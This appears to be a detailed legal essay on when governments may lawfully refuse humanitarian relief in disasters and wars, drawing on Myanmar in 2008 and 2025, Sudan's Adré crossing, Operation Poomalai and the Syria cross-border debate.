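Records of the ASEAN ministers' meeting on 19 May would help to settle whether the threat helped or hindered entry if they showed whether anyone used it to persuade Myanmar. The junta's instructions to its visa officials before and after 7 May would also help. The visa figures alone are not enough, because approvals were already so close to zero that a harmful effect would hardly appear in them.

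One participant in the June panel said that ships could have carried out the threat by unloading supplies and medical staff onto flat boats, which could have reached some of the remotest villages. This was a serious argument because the relief effort was weakest in the southern delta. Another participant replied that the junta, which had 400,000 troops according to Britain's foreign secretary, would have taken the boats for the start of an invasion and sent soldiers. Boats might have delivered food to some villages for a few days, but the UN's humanitarian officials thought that forced deliveries could cause more deaths, and the agencies in Yangon would have risked losing the access they had.

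### Deaths after the storm

Aid officials expected the delay to kill many people. On 25 May John Holmes, the UN's emergency relief coordinator, was still warning of a second wave of deaths from disease and poor nutrition. When agencies gained better access, they found no epidemics or mass starvation. Cohen acknowledges this but still believes that the junta's conduct caused many needless deaths. OCHA had reported on 19 May that cases of severe watery diarrhoea were within the normal seasonal range.

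The official death toll does not show how many people died because aid was delayed. It rose from 22,500 on 6 May to 77,738 on 16 May, mainly because officials were still counting the storm's victims, and then did not change for weeks. It also does not separate people who drowned on the first night from those who died later of infected wounds or dirty water. A survey could have produced an estimate by asking families when and how each person had died, and comparing villages that received aid early with similar ones that received it late.

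No epidemic occurred, so the worst predictions did not come true, but there may still have been thousands of scattered deaths among 2.4 million people. In the worst-hit townships, roughly three-quarters of the people had received no recorded aid after three weeks. Earlier help would probably have saved some lives, but any particular number would be a guess. The deaths are also hard to estimate because monasteries, neighbours and private donors fed and sheltered many people whom the agencies' early figures missed.

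### The 2025 earthquake

On 28 March 2025 a magnitude 7.7 earthquake struck central Myanmar near the cities of Mandalay and Sagaing, killing more than 3,700 people by the military's count. The army, which had seized power again in 2021, was fighting a civil war, and its opponents held much of the countryside around Sagaing. This time the army's leader, Min Aung Hlaing, appealed for foreign help on the day of the disaster. Rescue teams from China, India, Russia, Thailand and elsewhere arrived within days.

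The military was now obstructing aid on roads inside the country rather than at the border. The UN human rights office said in early April that the military was keeping some aid from areas where it thought people opposed its rule. Soldiers opened fire as a Chinese Red Cross convoy travelled through Shan State on 1 April. The military said they had fired warning shots because nobody had told it about the convoy. It declared a ceasefire the next day, but the UN office received reports of further attacks. The junta also refused to admit foreign journalists, citing shortages of water, power and hotel rooms. Their absence made it harder to check how the junta treated opposition areas.

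Local volunteers and charities did much of the first rescue work, often by hand. The opposition's National Unity Government announced a two-week pause in offensive operations in the earthquake zone and offered to work with the UN and NGOs in areas it controlled. Groups based on the Thai border had supplied opposition areas in eastern Myanmar for years without the military's permission. They were hundreds of kilometres from the worst damage, so sending money to volunteers already there was more practical than sending trucks.

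In 2008 a single government could admit aid workers to the whole delta, so Ban and ASEAN knew whom they had to persuade. In 2025 aid workers with a visa from the junta could reach villages held by its opponents only if the army and the local fighters also agreed to let convoys cross the front line.

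## Whose consent is needed, and when a refusal is arbitrary

Two 1977 treaties contain the main rules on wartime relief, and both seem to contradict themselves. Article 70 of Additional Protocol I, which covers wars between states, provides that if civilians lack essential supplies, impartial relief "shall be undertaken", but "subject to the agreement of the Parties concerned". Article 18(2) of Additional Protocol II, which covers civil wars, has nearly the same wording but requires the consent of "the High Contracting Party concerned", meaning a state that has joined the treaty. The word "shall" implies an obligation, but a government that is free to refuse consent is not obliged to allow relief.

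Common Article 3 of the four Geneva Conventions of 1949 applies to every civil war. It lets an impartial humanitarian body, such as the ICRC, "offer its services to the Parties to the conflict", and it does not mention consent. But governments lose the right to refuse only when they occupy territory whose people they cannot supply, or when the UN Security Council has made a binding decision.

### Where the ban on arbitrary refusal comes from

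None of these articles contains the word "arbitrary". Akande and Gillard (2016), in *Arbitrary Withholding of Consent to Humanitarian Relief Operations in Armed Conflict*, derive the ban on arbitrary refusal partly from the wording. A lawyer reading a treaty has to give every phrase some effect. If a government could refuse for any reason, "shall be undertaken" would mean nothing, and if relief had to go ahead regardless, "subject to" would mean nothing. Both phrases have an effect if the government must agree unless it has a good reason not to. This argument convincingly shows that the freedom to refuse has limits, but not where they are, because a rule that allowed refusal only for urgent military reasons would reconcile the two phrases equally well.

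During the negotiations on the protocols, West Germany's delegate, Michael Bothe, said that states did not have "absolute and unlimited freedom" to refuse relief and needed "valid reasons", not "arbitrary or capricious ones". The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and the Netherlands supported him, and nobody objected. This is good evidence for wars between states. The evidence for civil wars is weaker, as Akande and Gillard cite similar remarks only from Belgium and West Germany. Bothe also co-wrote a leading commentary on the protocols and advised on the Oxford Guidance of 2016, so several of the authorities for the rule come partly from him.

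Akande and Gillard also rely on what states and international bodies have done since. The UN's 1998 principles on displaced people and a 2003 resolution by the Institute of International Law both prohibit arbitrary refusal. UN bodies have condemned "arbitrary denial" of access in Syria, South Sudan and Yemen. The UN Human Rights Committee raised the prohibition with Sudan in 2014, ten years before the dispute over Adré, but did not explain what counts as arbitrary. Most of these texts are not binding, but governments voted for several of them, and those governments would now find it hard to claim that they may refuse relief for any reason they like.

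Critics accept that there are limits on refusing consent but question the word "arbitrary". A commentary on the Guidance, Just Security's *Oxford Guidance on Humanitarian Relief Operations*, points out that the word came into use through the ICRC's account of the negotiations, and that the ICRC now mostly speaks of "unlawful denial of consent". In 2015 the ICRC tied unlawful denial to breaches of a party's existing duties under the law of war, while Akande and Gillard also borrow tests from human rights cases about detention, killing and the loss of nationality. Those tests are reasonable, but they have less support in the law of war.

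Marco Sassòli, a Geneva law professor whom the Oxford team consulted, objected on practical grounds that telling a general he is acting arbitrarily is an inefficient way to open a negotiation with him.

### Whose consent counts in a civil war

Lawyers disagree about who must consent when rebels hold an area that trucks can reach directly from a neighbouring country. Some think the rebels' agreement is enough. Common Article 3 allows an agency to make its offer to either side, so they argue that a side that accepts can let the agency in even if the other side objects. They also read Protocol II as not requiring the government's consent in this case, because a government is not "concerned" by relief that never crosses land under its control.

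EJIL: Talk!'s *The Oxford Guidance on the Law Relating to Humanitarian Relief Operations* reports that most of the experts consulted for the Guidance were not persuaded by this reading of Protocol II. They thought that a state is plainly concerned by foreign relief on its own territory, and noted that the article refers to "the" state concerned, which assumes that there always is one. The argument from wording is stronger, because the first argument assumes an answer to the question in dispute. The Oxford Institute for Ethics, Law and Armed Conflict considers Common Article 3's silence a weak basis for so large an exception to sovereignty. The exception would in any case cover only impartial humanitarian bodies, not foreign governments.

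Another argument depends on which treaties a government has joined. In a 2023 review of the debate for a blog on armed groups, Pavlovicová reports that the scholars Sproson and Olabi argue that the consent clause in Protocol II protects only states that have joined it, which Syria had not done during its civil war. The lawyer Jelena Pejic replies that Protocol II covers wars in which rebels are strong enough to hold territory, while Common Article 3 also covers weaker rebellions. She reasons that if the government's consent is necessary even when the rebels are strong, it must also be necessary when the government has more control. Her reply works for a weak rebellion, but not for a strong one in a state that never joined Protocol II. Sproson and Olabi's argument does not apply at Adré, because Sudan joined the protocol in 2006.

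Pavlovicová thinks relief without the state's consent can be lawful. She relies partly on the International Court of Justice's ruling on humanitarian aid and intervention, but that ruling does not excuse a breach of territorial integrity.

As a compromise, the Oxford Guidance always requires the state's consent but gives the state "a more limited range of grounds" for refusing relief for civilians in territory that an armed group controls. It does not specify which grounds no longer apply. If a government has no officials or troops in a town and cannot enter it, it could hardly claim that it is already feeding the residents or that convoys would get in the way of its troops, but it could still object that the trucks were carrying weapons.

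Gillard had proposed a stricter version, requiring the government to show that the relief was really meant to benefit the armed group. Pavlovicová worries that this would encourage unfounded accusations. It might, but governments already make such accusations, and under Gillard's version they would at least have to support them. The compromise fits the wording of Protocol II better than the view that rebels' consent is enough. But the treaty contains no shorter list of grounds for refusal, so that part is more a sensible proposal than settled law.

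### The preconditions and the tests

A refusal can be arbitrary only if two conditions hold. Civilians must be short of essential supplies that the party responsible for them is not providing, and someone must have offered relief that is exclusively humanitarian and impartial. The shortage does not have to be a famine, since the treaty covers people "not adequately provided" with supplies. But a government may refuse a charity that feeds only one side's supporters, even if everyone else is hungry.

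If both conditions hold, the refusal is arbitrary when it fails any one of three tests.

Under one test, a refusal is arbitrary if it breaks another duty that the state owes to the civilians. A government may not refuse relief to starve them, to punish them for what the rebels did, or because they belong to an ethnic group that it associates with the enemy. It also may not keep out medicine on the ground that doctors might treat wounded rebels, because the wounded on every side are entitled to care. This test has the firmest legal basis, because such a refusal would be unlawful even without a rule against arbitrary refusals.

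Another test is necessity and proportionality. A government with a valid reason still acts arbitrarily if its ban lasts longer, covers a wider area or stops more kinds of goods than the reason requires. Akande and Gillard accept that a government may keep foreign staff away from a military operation, but they think a ban imposed for a valid security reason can become arbitrary if it continues until people's needs are severe. The government may be able to address its concern instead by searching trucks or fixing their routes and times.

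Under the remaining test, a refusal is arbitrary if it is made in an unreasonable, unjust or unpredictable way. Akande and Gillard would include refusals based on factual errors, such as when a government denies that people are hungry without a proper assessment. They would also include refusals based simply on sovereignty, national pride or the interests of the regime.

Under the Guidance, if a government refuses aid without giving a reason, others may presume that the refusal is arbitrary until the government shows that it had a valid reason. This rebuttable presumption goes further than the inference in the International Law Commission's work on disasters, which the Guidance cites in support.

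### An invented refusal

Suppose rebels hold a valley next to a border. The people there are down to one meal a day, and nobody is bringing them food. An impartial agency offers to take flour and medicine across the border. The government allows the medicine but blocks the flour for ten days. It says that its army is about to attack along the valley's only road and that a large convoy would be in the way.

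Both preconditions are met, since there is a shortage and the offer is impartial. The refusal does not seem to break another duty, because the medicine gets through, the government is not trying to starve anyone, and people who are eating one meal a day will probably survive ten more days of it. The ban is no longer or wider than the attack requires, and the government has given a reason that the agency can check against events. The refusal is therefore lawful, even under the Oxford compromise, because the army really is about to fight on that road.

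Each row below changes one fact and leaves the rest of the story as it was.

| Changed fact | Is the refusal arbitrary? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The attack ends after ten days, but the ban lasts three months | Yes | The ban outlasts the reason for it |
| A second road reaches the valley, far from the fighting | Yes | The trucks could go that way |
| The ban also covers medicine, because rebels might receive it | Yes | Wounded rebels are entitled to care |
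| The ban applies only to villages of one ethnic group | Yes | It discriminates |
| A secret order shows that the army wants hunger to empty the valley | Yes | The law forbids starving civilians as a method of war |
| The government gives no reason | Presumably | It can still rebut the presumption by showing that it had planned an attack |

The three-month ban would be lawful if the government had let another impartial agency bring in enough flour, because the people would no longer be short of food. It would also be lawful if the original agency meant to feed only the families of rebel fighters.

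Two rows show how hard the tests can be to apply. In one, the government may have an honest reason for saying little, because no army wants to announce an attack in advance. The government could still cite military operations without giving a date. In the row with the secret order, the government does exactly what it did in the original story. Only its intention is different, and aid agencies can seldom prove intention. The necessity test is easier to use because it depends mainly on how long the ban lasts, where it applies and what it stops, which outsiders can usually observe.

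### Starvation as a war crime

A state or armed group that arbitrarily refuses aid breaches international law, while a court can imprison an individual for the war crime of starvation. The International Criminal Court's Rome Statute defines this crime as intentionally using starvation of civilians as a method of warfare by depriving them of things they need to survive, expressly including "wilfully impeding relief supplies". The delegates who negotiated the details agreed that the crime could cover medicine and, in certain circumstances, blankets as well as food and drink.

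The Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court originally made starving civilians as a method of warfare a crime only in wars between states, although the 1977 protocols to the Geneva Conventions forbid it in civil wars too. In December 2019 the court's member states adopted an amendment that extended the crime to civil wars, but the amendment applies only to members that have ratified it. Sudan is not a member. The court can try crimes committed in Darfur because the Security Council referred the situation there in 2005, but it is unsettled whether the court could apply the amendment to Sudanese officials.

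Many arbitrary refusals would not amount to the war crime of starvation. An official who bans flour for three months out of excessive caution may be acting arbitrarily, but he is not using hunger as a weapon. The crime may also require more severe suffering than an arbitrary refusal does. Just Security notes that an ICRC commentary defines starvation as subjecting people to famine, which is far worse than being inadequately supplied.

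According to Just Security, the Oxford definition is also circular. To decide whether an official committed the crime by impeding relief, a court may have to ask whether the refusal was unlawful, and the Guidance's examples of unlawful refusals include those intended to starve civilians. The problem is limited. A court could rely on the protocols' separate ban on starvation, or find the refusal unlawful because it was disproportionate and then consider intent separately.

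Akande and Gillard argue that "arbitrary" can describe even a deliberate plan to starve a town, though the word sounds odd there. They say international tribunals have never limited the word to decisions made on a whim, and have found carefully reasoned decisions arbitrary because the reasons did not justify the conduct.

### The closure of Adré

Sudan's army-led government told the UN in July 2023 that it had no objection to relief crossing from Chad. It withdrew that permission on 21 February 2024. According to ReliefWeb, the UN refugee agency was then planning to send household supplies to more than 2,400 displaced families in North Darfur.

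According to Dabanga's *Chad-Sudan aid supply ban leaves Darfur families 'teetering on the edge'*, the acting foreign minister, Ali El Sadig, repeated the arms-smuggling charge to the World Food Programme. The worry had some basis, since UN sanctions experts had reported credible allegations of arms supplies to the RSF through northern Chad a month earlier.

Both preconditions were met. By August 2024 monitors counted more than 6 million people without secure access to food across Darfur, and there was famine in the Zamzam camp, according to The EastAfrican's *Sudan to allow use of Adre border crossing to facilitate aid*. The UN was offering impartial relief, and the government could not feed people in RSF-controlled areas. Its ambassador's complaint about "old figures" would have been more persuasive if the government had produced a proper assessment of its own.

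Keeping weapons from the RSF was a legitimate aim, but the ban was a poor way to pursue it because it stopped the UN's trucks and not the traders. The government could instead have asked for inspections in Chad. When the army-led Sovereignty Council reopened Adré in August 2024, it attached "agreed-upon regulations" to the permission (Sudan Embassy in the Netherlands, 2024). The government therefore needed a good explanation for why similar rules would not have been acceptable in February.

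In its defence, the government could argue that it offered other routes. A government may prescribe the route that relief takes, so long as supplies can get through quickly. According to Sudan Tribune's *Sudan confirms approval of humanitarian access through three neighbouring countries* (2024), the government approved relief through Tine on 6 March 2024, subject to a technical agreement. It authorised 237 trucks for that route and also agreed to the use of crossings from Egypt and South Sudan.

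The two EU officials called the ban a flagrant violation of the law in their statement of 1 March, five days before the government approved Tine. Their accusation was already plausible, since the government had closed the route without opening another. After the approval, it was harder to sustain for a few months, then became easier again in the summer. By August heavy rain had made Tine largely impassable, as ReliefWeb reported, and Adré was the shortest and most effective way into Darfur. The ban was almost certainly arbitrary by then, because the need had become extreme and the government had not opened an adequate substitute.

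The case for a war crime is weaker. Approving the Tine crossing does not fit easily with a plan to starve Darfur, although a government with such a plan might open a bad road to disguise it. A prosecutor would need internal orders, or evidence that officials knew how little aid was getting through and intended that result.

### Three months at a time

Since 15 August 2024 the government has kept Adré open through a series of short renewals. The first came on 13 November, two days before the permission ran out, according to OCHA's *Humanitarian Coordinator in Sudan welcomes the decision to keep Adre border crossing* (2024). The government announced the next one late, on 17 February 2025, with effect from 16 February, according to Sudan Tribune's *Sudan extends aid corridor to Chad for three months* (2025).

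In 2026, Sudan's government continued to extend the opening of the Adré crossing three months at a time, at short notice. It announced the January to March extension on 31 December, according to SUNA's *Sudan Extends Adré Border Crossing for Humanitarian Aid Until March 2026* (2025), and the April to June extension on 31 March, according to SUNA's *Sudan Extends Opening of Adré Border Crossing for Humanitarian Aid* (2026). It gave the UN one day's notice of the July to September extension.

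An agency that does not know whether its main route will be open next week will find it hard to hire trucks or stock warehouses before the rains. Short renewals make access unpredictable, but they are hard to call arbitrary refusals, because Sudan's government has not refused since August 2024. Once a government consents, a different rule requires it to allow and facilitate "rapid and unimpeded passage" and to apply its procedures in good faith. EJIL: Talk! notes that most problems with relief arise at this stage. Permission for a year, with a right to suspend it if inspectors found weapons, would protect Sudan's security about as well as short renewals and make relief much easier to plan.

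Some members of the government want the crossing shut. The finance minister, Gibril Ibrahim, called for its immediate closure because, he said, it supplied the RSF, according to Dabanga's *Sudan Finance Minister calls for Chad border crossing 'to be closed today'*. That argument is now harder to make because the government has a monitoring mechanism at the crossing and, according to SUNA's report of the latest extension, thanked the UN for cooperating with it. If the government closed Adré again, it would have to explain why monitoring had failed.

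The crossing has carried a fairly steady amount of aid. In roughly the first eight months after it reopened, nearly 1,600 trucks brought in 52,500 tonnes for some 2.3 million people, according to Radio Tamazuj's *UN pleased that Adre crossing on Chad-Sudan border remains open to humanitarians*. In the first eight months of 2026, trucks carried just over 50,000 tonnes across, according to OCHA. Tom Fletcher, the UN's emergency relief coordinator, thanked the authorities "in both countries" for the October extension.

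### Two governments that want agencies to register

In 2026 the RSF began to claim a formal say over relief. Ayin, a Sudanese news outlet, reported in May that Tasis, the coalition government the RSF leads, had told international aid organisations to register with it and open headquarters in Nyala, the capital of South Darfur. Those that did not comply within 30 days would have to stop work in RSF territory. The army-led government summoned the organisations and the UN's humanitarian coordinator, and its foreign ministry warned that registering with Tasis would violate Sudan's sovereignty.

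The UN treats the army-led government as the government of Sudan, so if a state's consent is always necessary, agencies registered in Nyala still need that government's permission. If rebels' consent is enough, Tasis can admit relief from Chad. In either case, Tasis may not expel agencies at will. An armed group has the same duty as a state to let relief through, and it may impose practical controls, which could include a register of staff and vehicles, only in good faith. A requirement to have a headquarters in Nyala is harder to justify, because its main use is to support Tasis's claim to be a government.

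The army's government can legitimately object if an agency signs a document that recognises Tasis as the government of Sudan. But it goes too far if it treats every written arrangement with the RSF as a breach of sovereignty. Common Article 3 allows agencies to offer their services to both sides, and the Guidance says such offers do not change either side's legal status. An agreement limited to routes, permits and the safety of drivers should not change that status either.

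If either side expelled aid agencies, the legality of the expulsion would depend on how it affected civilians. An expulsion matters less if other impartial organisations can do the same work, as EJIL: Talk! says of obstruction in general. Other organisations are unlikely to be able to do so in Darfur and Kordofan. Ismail Hajana, who heads a forum of Sudanese NGOs, told Ayin that nobody could currently replace the agencies. Monitors had confirmed famine in El Fasher and Kadugli, and at least 20 other districts were at immediate risk.

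Relief continued after the demand, though in places on a small scale. In late June 2026 the UN's partners finished handing out cash to 250 families in West Darfur, according to UN News, while other organisations near the Chadian border suspended work because of fighting and communications failures. Ali Youssef Al-Sharif, a former foreign minister in the army-led government, has suggested that agencies could open offices in RSF territory without breaching Sudan's sovereignty if they kept their headquarters in Khartoum. This would partly meet the army's objection, but Tasis would have to drop its demand for headquarters in Nyala.

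## What an arbitrary refusal permits outsiders to do

A government that arbitrarily refuses relief breaks international law, but this does not give anyone else a general right to bring the relief in. Gillard reached this conclusion in her study of cross-border operations and conceded that it might seem counter-intuitive. She thought states and the UN could lawfully enter without consent only in "extremely limited circumstances". Gillard (2024) described the rule on consent in the same way at a conference on military law more than a decade later.

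A state that breaks an international obligation must stop the breach and make good the damage, but it keeps the power it misused. If a government wrongly denies a visa to a foreign diplomat, the diplomat's own government may protest or retaliate within limits, but the diplomat still may not enter. Likewise, a government that wrongly blocks a food convoy has withheld consent it owed, but the convoy still lacks that consent. The rule also matters in practice because a court will seldom decide in time whether a refusal was arbitrary. If an arbitrary refusal permitted entry, that decision would fall to the outsiders who want to enter, some of whom might have reasons other than delivering aid.

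The rule gives hungry people little recourse when a state arbitrarily refuses aid. Gillard knew of no attempt, through legal proceedings or otherwise, to hold a state responsible for such a refusal. She suggested that no other state considers itself injured enough to sue. This lack of enforcement is the best argument for some kind of exception.

In the first article of the Geneva Conventions, states promise to obey the Conventions and to "ensure respect" for them. Michael Bothe, West Germany's delegate in the negotiations on the 1977 protocols, argues that a state keeps this promise when it delivers relief after an arbitrary refusal. Gillard replies that lawyers generally agree that the promise does not permit a state to violate other rules. Her reply is convincing, because if the promise overrode territorial integrity for food deliveries, it would be hard to explain why it did not also override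 it for soldiers sent to stop a massacre.

### Countermeasures

States and international organisations have two general defences left. Each accepts that entering without consent is a breach and offers an excuse for it.

A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act, such as suspending duties under a trade treaty, that an injured state uses to press a state that has broken its obligations to comply with them. Suppose a neighbouring state has offered flour to people starving in a valley, and the host government keeps blocking it for three months after any military reason has passed. The neighbour wants to send the flour anyway and call it a countermeasure.

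A neighbouring state could probably claim to be an injured state, because the government rejected its offer of aid. A distant state that had offered nothing could not easily make that claim. But a countermeasure by an injured state must aim to make the wrongdoer comply, and Gillard points out that a relief convoy instead performs the duty the government has neglected. A countermeasure must also be proportionate to the harm the acting state has suffered, and the neighbour has suffered almost none because the hungry people are not its own. Nor may a countermeasure involve the threat or use of force, so the trucks could not have an armed escort to push past a checkpoint.

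Some lawyers try to avoid the requirement of injury by arguing that states owe compliance with the rules on relief to the whole international community, so any state may respond to a breach. The International Law Commission left open whether international law allows this. Since Gillard wrote, many governments have frozen Russian state assets over the invasion of Ukraine, and some lawyers justify the freeze as a countermeasure of this kind. That practice makes it easier to argue that uninjured states may act, but it does not help meet the requirement of purpose, where the case for a food convoy is weakest.

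### Necessity

Necessity excuses an unlawful act if it was the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril, and if it did not seriously harm an essential interest of the other state or of the international community. Gillard thinks preventing severe civilian suffering can count as an essential interest of the whole international community. To rely on necessity, an international organisation must also be responsible for protecting the interest in question. The World Food Programme would easily meet that condition in a famine.

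Gillard concludes that necessity could justify a single delivery of life-saving supplies to people in extreme need in a particular place, if there is no alternative. Every condition for necessity is harder to meet for a long programme.

| Condition | One convoy to a starving valley | A UN programme lasting years |
|---|---|---|
| Grave and imminent peril | Met if people will soon die without food | Easier to show for particular towns and months than for a whole region |
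| No other way to help | Met if no agency with permission can get there | Not met wherever permitted relief gets through |
| No serious harm to the state's essential interests | Probably met, because the trucks unload and leave | Doubtful, because outsiders control entry to part of the country for years |

The closure of the Adré crossing shows that a plea of necessity can depend on the weather. In the spring of 2024 the UN could hardly have made that plea for a convoy through Adré, because relief could enter through Tine. By August rain had largely closed the Tine route and there was famine in Darfur, so the argument for an emergency convoy was much stronger. That argument would not have justified the regular traffic that now uses Adré.

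Strictly speaking, necessity does not depend on whether the refusal was arbitrary. A government might have a valid reason for closing a road even though people at the end of it are starving. Gillard accepts that necessity could arguably apply in that case too, but adds that the government's reason would probably no longer be valid by the time people were so badly off.

### Private organisations and their donors

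NGOs need neither defence, because they are bound by the host state's law and not by the rules on sovereignty. Their staff can be prosecuted in local courts, unlike UN staff, who ordinarily have immunity.

Even so, NGO workers who enter without permission remain civilians, and neither side may attack them or their supplies. The government may turn them back or seize their cargo, but it may not punish anyone for providing medical care, even to wounded enemy fighters. A prosecutor could therefore charge a surgeon with crossing the border illegally but not with operating on a rebel. A driver carrying flour has no similar protection against a charge of supporting the enemy.

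This gives foreign governments a less risky way to help. A state that knowingly helps another state or an international organisation break international law shares responsibility for the breach. An NGO that crosses a border breaks only domestic law, so a government that pays for the NGO's supplies does not incur that responsibility. Gillard thinks such indirect support is probably the approach least likely to raise legal concerns, provided the donor makes very sure the relief is impartial. She also notes that a donor can more easily rebut accusations of funding rebels if it gives goods instead of money.

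The distinction matters even though the valley receives the same flour whoever owns the truck. A foreign government that sends a truck across the border brings its authority with it, whereas an NGO can claim no authority there. The neighbouring state still has a legal problem if it lets the NGO cross from its territory, because the International Court of Justice held in a 1949 case between Britain and Albania that a state may not knowingly let others use its territory for acts contrary to the rights of other states.

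### The Nicaragua judgment

Lawyers who favour unauthorised relief often rely on a paragraph in the International Court of Justice's *Activités militaires et paramilitaires*, the 1986 judgment in Nicaragua's case against the United States. The US government had financed, trained and armed the contras, rebels trying to overthrow Nicaragua's government. From October 1984, Congress limited its funding to "humanitarian assistance", such as food, clothing and medicine.

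The Court condemned the earlier support as unlawful intervention. In paragraph 242, it said that "strictly humanitarian aid" to people or forces in another country, whatever their politics, could not be regarded as unlawful intervention "or as in any other way contrary to international law". Gillard's quotation leaves out that last phrase, which is the most useful part for her opponents because, read on its own, it seems to excuse a breach of territorial integrity as well as intervention.

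The facts of the case suggest a narrower meaning. The Court was considering American support for rebels already fighting inside Nicaragua and along its borders, not American officials driving food into the country without permission, and it did not discuss consent. The Swiss lawyer Dietrich Schindler, whom Gillard cites, reads the paragraph as allowing outsiders to make supplies available to a party to a war, including rebels, but not to enter another state to deliver them. Elsewhere in the judgment, the Court held that unauthorised American flights over Nicaragua violated its sovereignty. These were military flights, so the ruling does not settle the question for relief planes, but the Court evidently treated crossing a border as a separate matter from interfering in politics. The paragraph therefore gives a donor a good legal justification for handing over flour at the border, but a much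 weaker one for driving it into the country without consent.

The Court also required aid to go "without discrimination" to everyone in need in Nicaragua, "not merely to the contras and their dependents", a condition the American programme would have had difficulty meeting. In paragraph 246 the judges rejected an opposition group's request as a justification for intervention, because any state could then intervene in another whenever an opposition group there invited it. That reasoning makes it harder to argue that rebels can consent on the state's behalf, but it does not rule out impartial relief at their invitation, because such relief is not intervention.

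### Operation Poomalai

A year after the judgment, India delivered relief to Sri Lanka without its consent. Sri Lankan troops were besieging Jaffna, a city in the Tamil north of the island, during an offensive against the Tamil Tigers. India first sent supplies by sea, but Sri Lankan forces intercepted the boats. Two days later, on 4 June 1987, the Indian air force dropped supplies over the city in Operation Poomalai. Fighter jets escorted the transport planes.

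Sri Lanka accused India of violating its sovereignty and territorial integrity. According to the accounts Gillard collects, Pakistan, Bangladesh, Nepal and the Maldives also protested. The United States expressed regret and declined to say more, and the UN Secretary-General urged both countries to show restraint. India defended the airdrop as a "mercy mission".

The case would help supporters of unauthorised relief if it were evidence of a rule of customary law. Such a rule requires a general practice among states that believe the law permits or requires what they are doing. India neither claimed a legal right to drop the supplies nor called the operation a countermeasure. The five South Asian governments that objected had the most reason to care about the precedent. The mild reaction elsewhere is poor evidence that states thought the airdrop was legal, because it may reflect sympathy for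 the people of Jaffna, a wish not to quarrel with India, or a lack of interest.

The airdrop resembles the single emergency delivery that Gillard thinks necessity might cover, and it probably did little lasting harm to Sri Lanka's control of its territory. India would still have had to show that people in Jaffna were in extreme danger and that no permitted agency could supply them. The fighter escort would have counted against India because it made the drop look like a threat. Within two months Sri Lanka signed an accord that brought Indian troops to the island, and governments that worry about where unauthorised relief may lead can cite this sequence.

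### The dispute over Syria

The argument became urgent in Syria, where Damascus was blocking relief from Turkey and Jordan to rebel-held areas. In *Cross-border Humanitarian Aid in Syria Has Legal Basis But Few Precedents* (Global Observatory, 2013), Tilman Rodenhäuser and Jérémie Labbé offered a "progressive" argument for delivering it anyway. According to the ICRC's study of customary law, warring parties must let relief pass "subject to their right of control", meaning their right to search and supervise it. Rodenhäuser and Labbé reasoned that a government can exercise this right only where it has control on the ground, and so cannot use it to forbid relief that never enters the area it controls. They also warned that Damascus might retaliate against agencies working from the capital.

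In April 2014, 35 lawyers went further, arguing in an open letter that if a government withheld consent arbitrarily, "the relief operation is lawful without consent". They also argued that UN agencies were impartial and that the consent of whoever controlled the route was enough (ReliefWeb, *There is no legal barrier to UN cross-border operations in Syria*). The signatories included Richard Goldstone, the former chief prosecutor of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal (Taipei Times, 2014). At the time, the UN estimated that 3.5 million Syrians lived in hard-to-reach areas. A day later, according to the American Society of International Law, the UN rejected the lawyers' call and said that it would need a stronger Security Council resolution.

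Modirzadeh (2014), in *Strong Words, Weak Arguments*, took the UN's side. She called the claim about arbitrary refusals "astonishing" and knew of no court decision, widely accepted commentary or body of state practice that supported it. The Security Council had already demanded that Syria allow access, and she argued that if Syria disobeyed, the Council, not UN agencies, had to decide how to respond. She also made a point which the signatories had missed, that even if an armed group can admit aid workers who are already in the country to the area it holds, it does not follow that the group can admit them across an international border. She thought necessity might cover a one-off delivery but not an operation of the size that the UN was planning.

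Modirzadeh made the stronger legal argument, particularly on arbitrary refusals, where the signatories assumed what they had to prove. But their letter had political weight. Senator Tim Kaine used it to tell Ban Ki-moon that the UN already had the authority to act and that anything less implied complicity with Damascus. Labbé (2014), in *In Syria, Practical Barriers to Humanitarian Aid Remain Stronger Than Legal Ones*, welcomed the support for the progressive reading but, as his title indicates, did not think law was the main obstacle.

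In response, Syria's ambassador to the UN, Ja'afari (2014), in *Letter dated 18 June 2014 from the Permanent Representative*, asked the Secretary-General to circulate a letter from Syrian and Arab lawyers to the Security Council. The lawyers argued that delivering aid without consent would amount to an attack and suggested that Syria could retaliate against convoys, according to *Syria says UN aid delivery without consent amounts to attack* (2014), which relays a Reuters report. Syria could legitimately complain about its sovereignty, but the threat was unlawful because aid workers who enter without permission are still civilians. Even so, a good legal opinion would not have been enough to protect convoy drivers.

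In July 2014 the Council authorised aid deliveries without Syria's consent, a step the Oxford Institute for Ethics, Law and Armed Conflict (2022) calls unprecedented. The dispute returned whenever the mandate was about to expire. In *2014 Is Not 2022* (2022), written for the American Relief Coalition for Syria, a group of Syrian diaspora aid organisations, Jack Sproson and Ibrahim Olabi argued that the mandate was only one of several legal grounds for UN relief to 4.1 million people in the north-west. They relied on the rebels' right to receive offers of aid, the Nicaragua judgment and the defences that excuse a breach. They added that NGOs could carry on in any case, with indirect help from states and the UN.

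Sproson and Olabi's case was in some respects stronger than the open letter's. In 2014 front lines had moved too fast for reliable talks with the people in control, but this was much less of a problem by 2022. They also had evidence that relief sent across the front lines from government territory was not an adequate substitute, and the plea of necessity depends on there being none. They could have added that years of UN deliveries had not detached the north-west from Syria, which would help to answer the worry about harm to Syria's essential interests. Their claim that, according to the International Court of Justice, truly impartial relief can "never" breach territorial integrity was weaker. They cited the Oxford Guidance by Akande and Gillard as an authority, yet Gillard had limited necessity to one-off deliveries.

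The lawyer Rebecca Barber made a similar argument from necessity in 2023, as Armed Groups and International Law (2023) recounts. The UN did not change its position. After the mandate lapsed that year, it worked through the crossings with Damascus's consent. The Tahrir Institute for Middle East Policy warned in *The New Cross-Border Predicament in Syria* (2023) that this let the government refuse access whenever agencies did not meet its conditions. A critic on the international law blog Völkerrechtsblog blamed the UN's Office of Legal Affairs, arguing that the crossings into the north-west were physically open and that the only obstacle to using them was the UN lawyers' reading of the law.

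The UN's position is too absolute if it means that a delivery is never lawful without consent or a Security Council decision, because necessity might cover an emergency convoy. But it is sound as a rule for a permanent programme. The UN also had more to lose than the lawyers who advised it to go ahead, because it had staff in Damascus.

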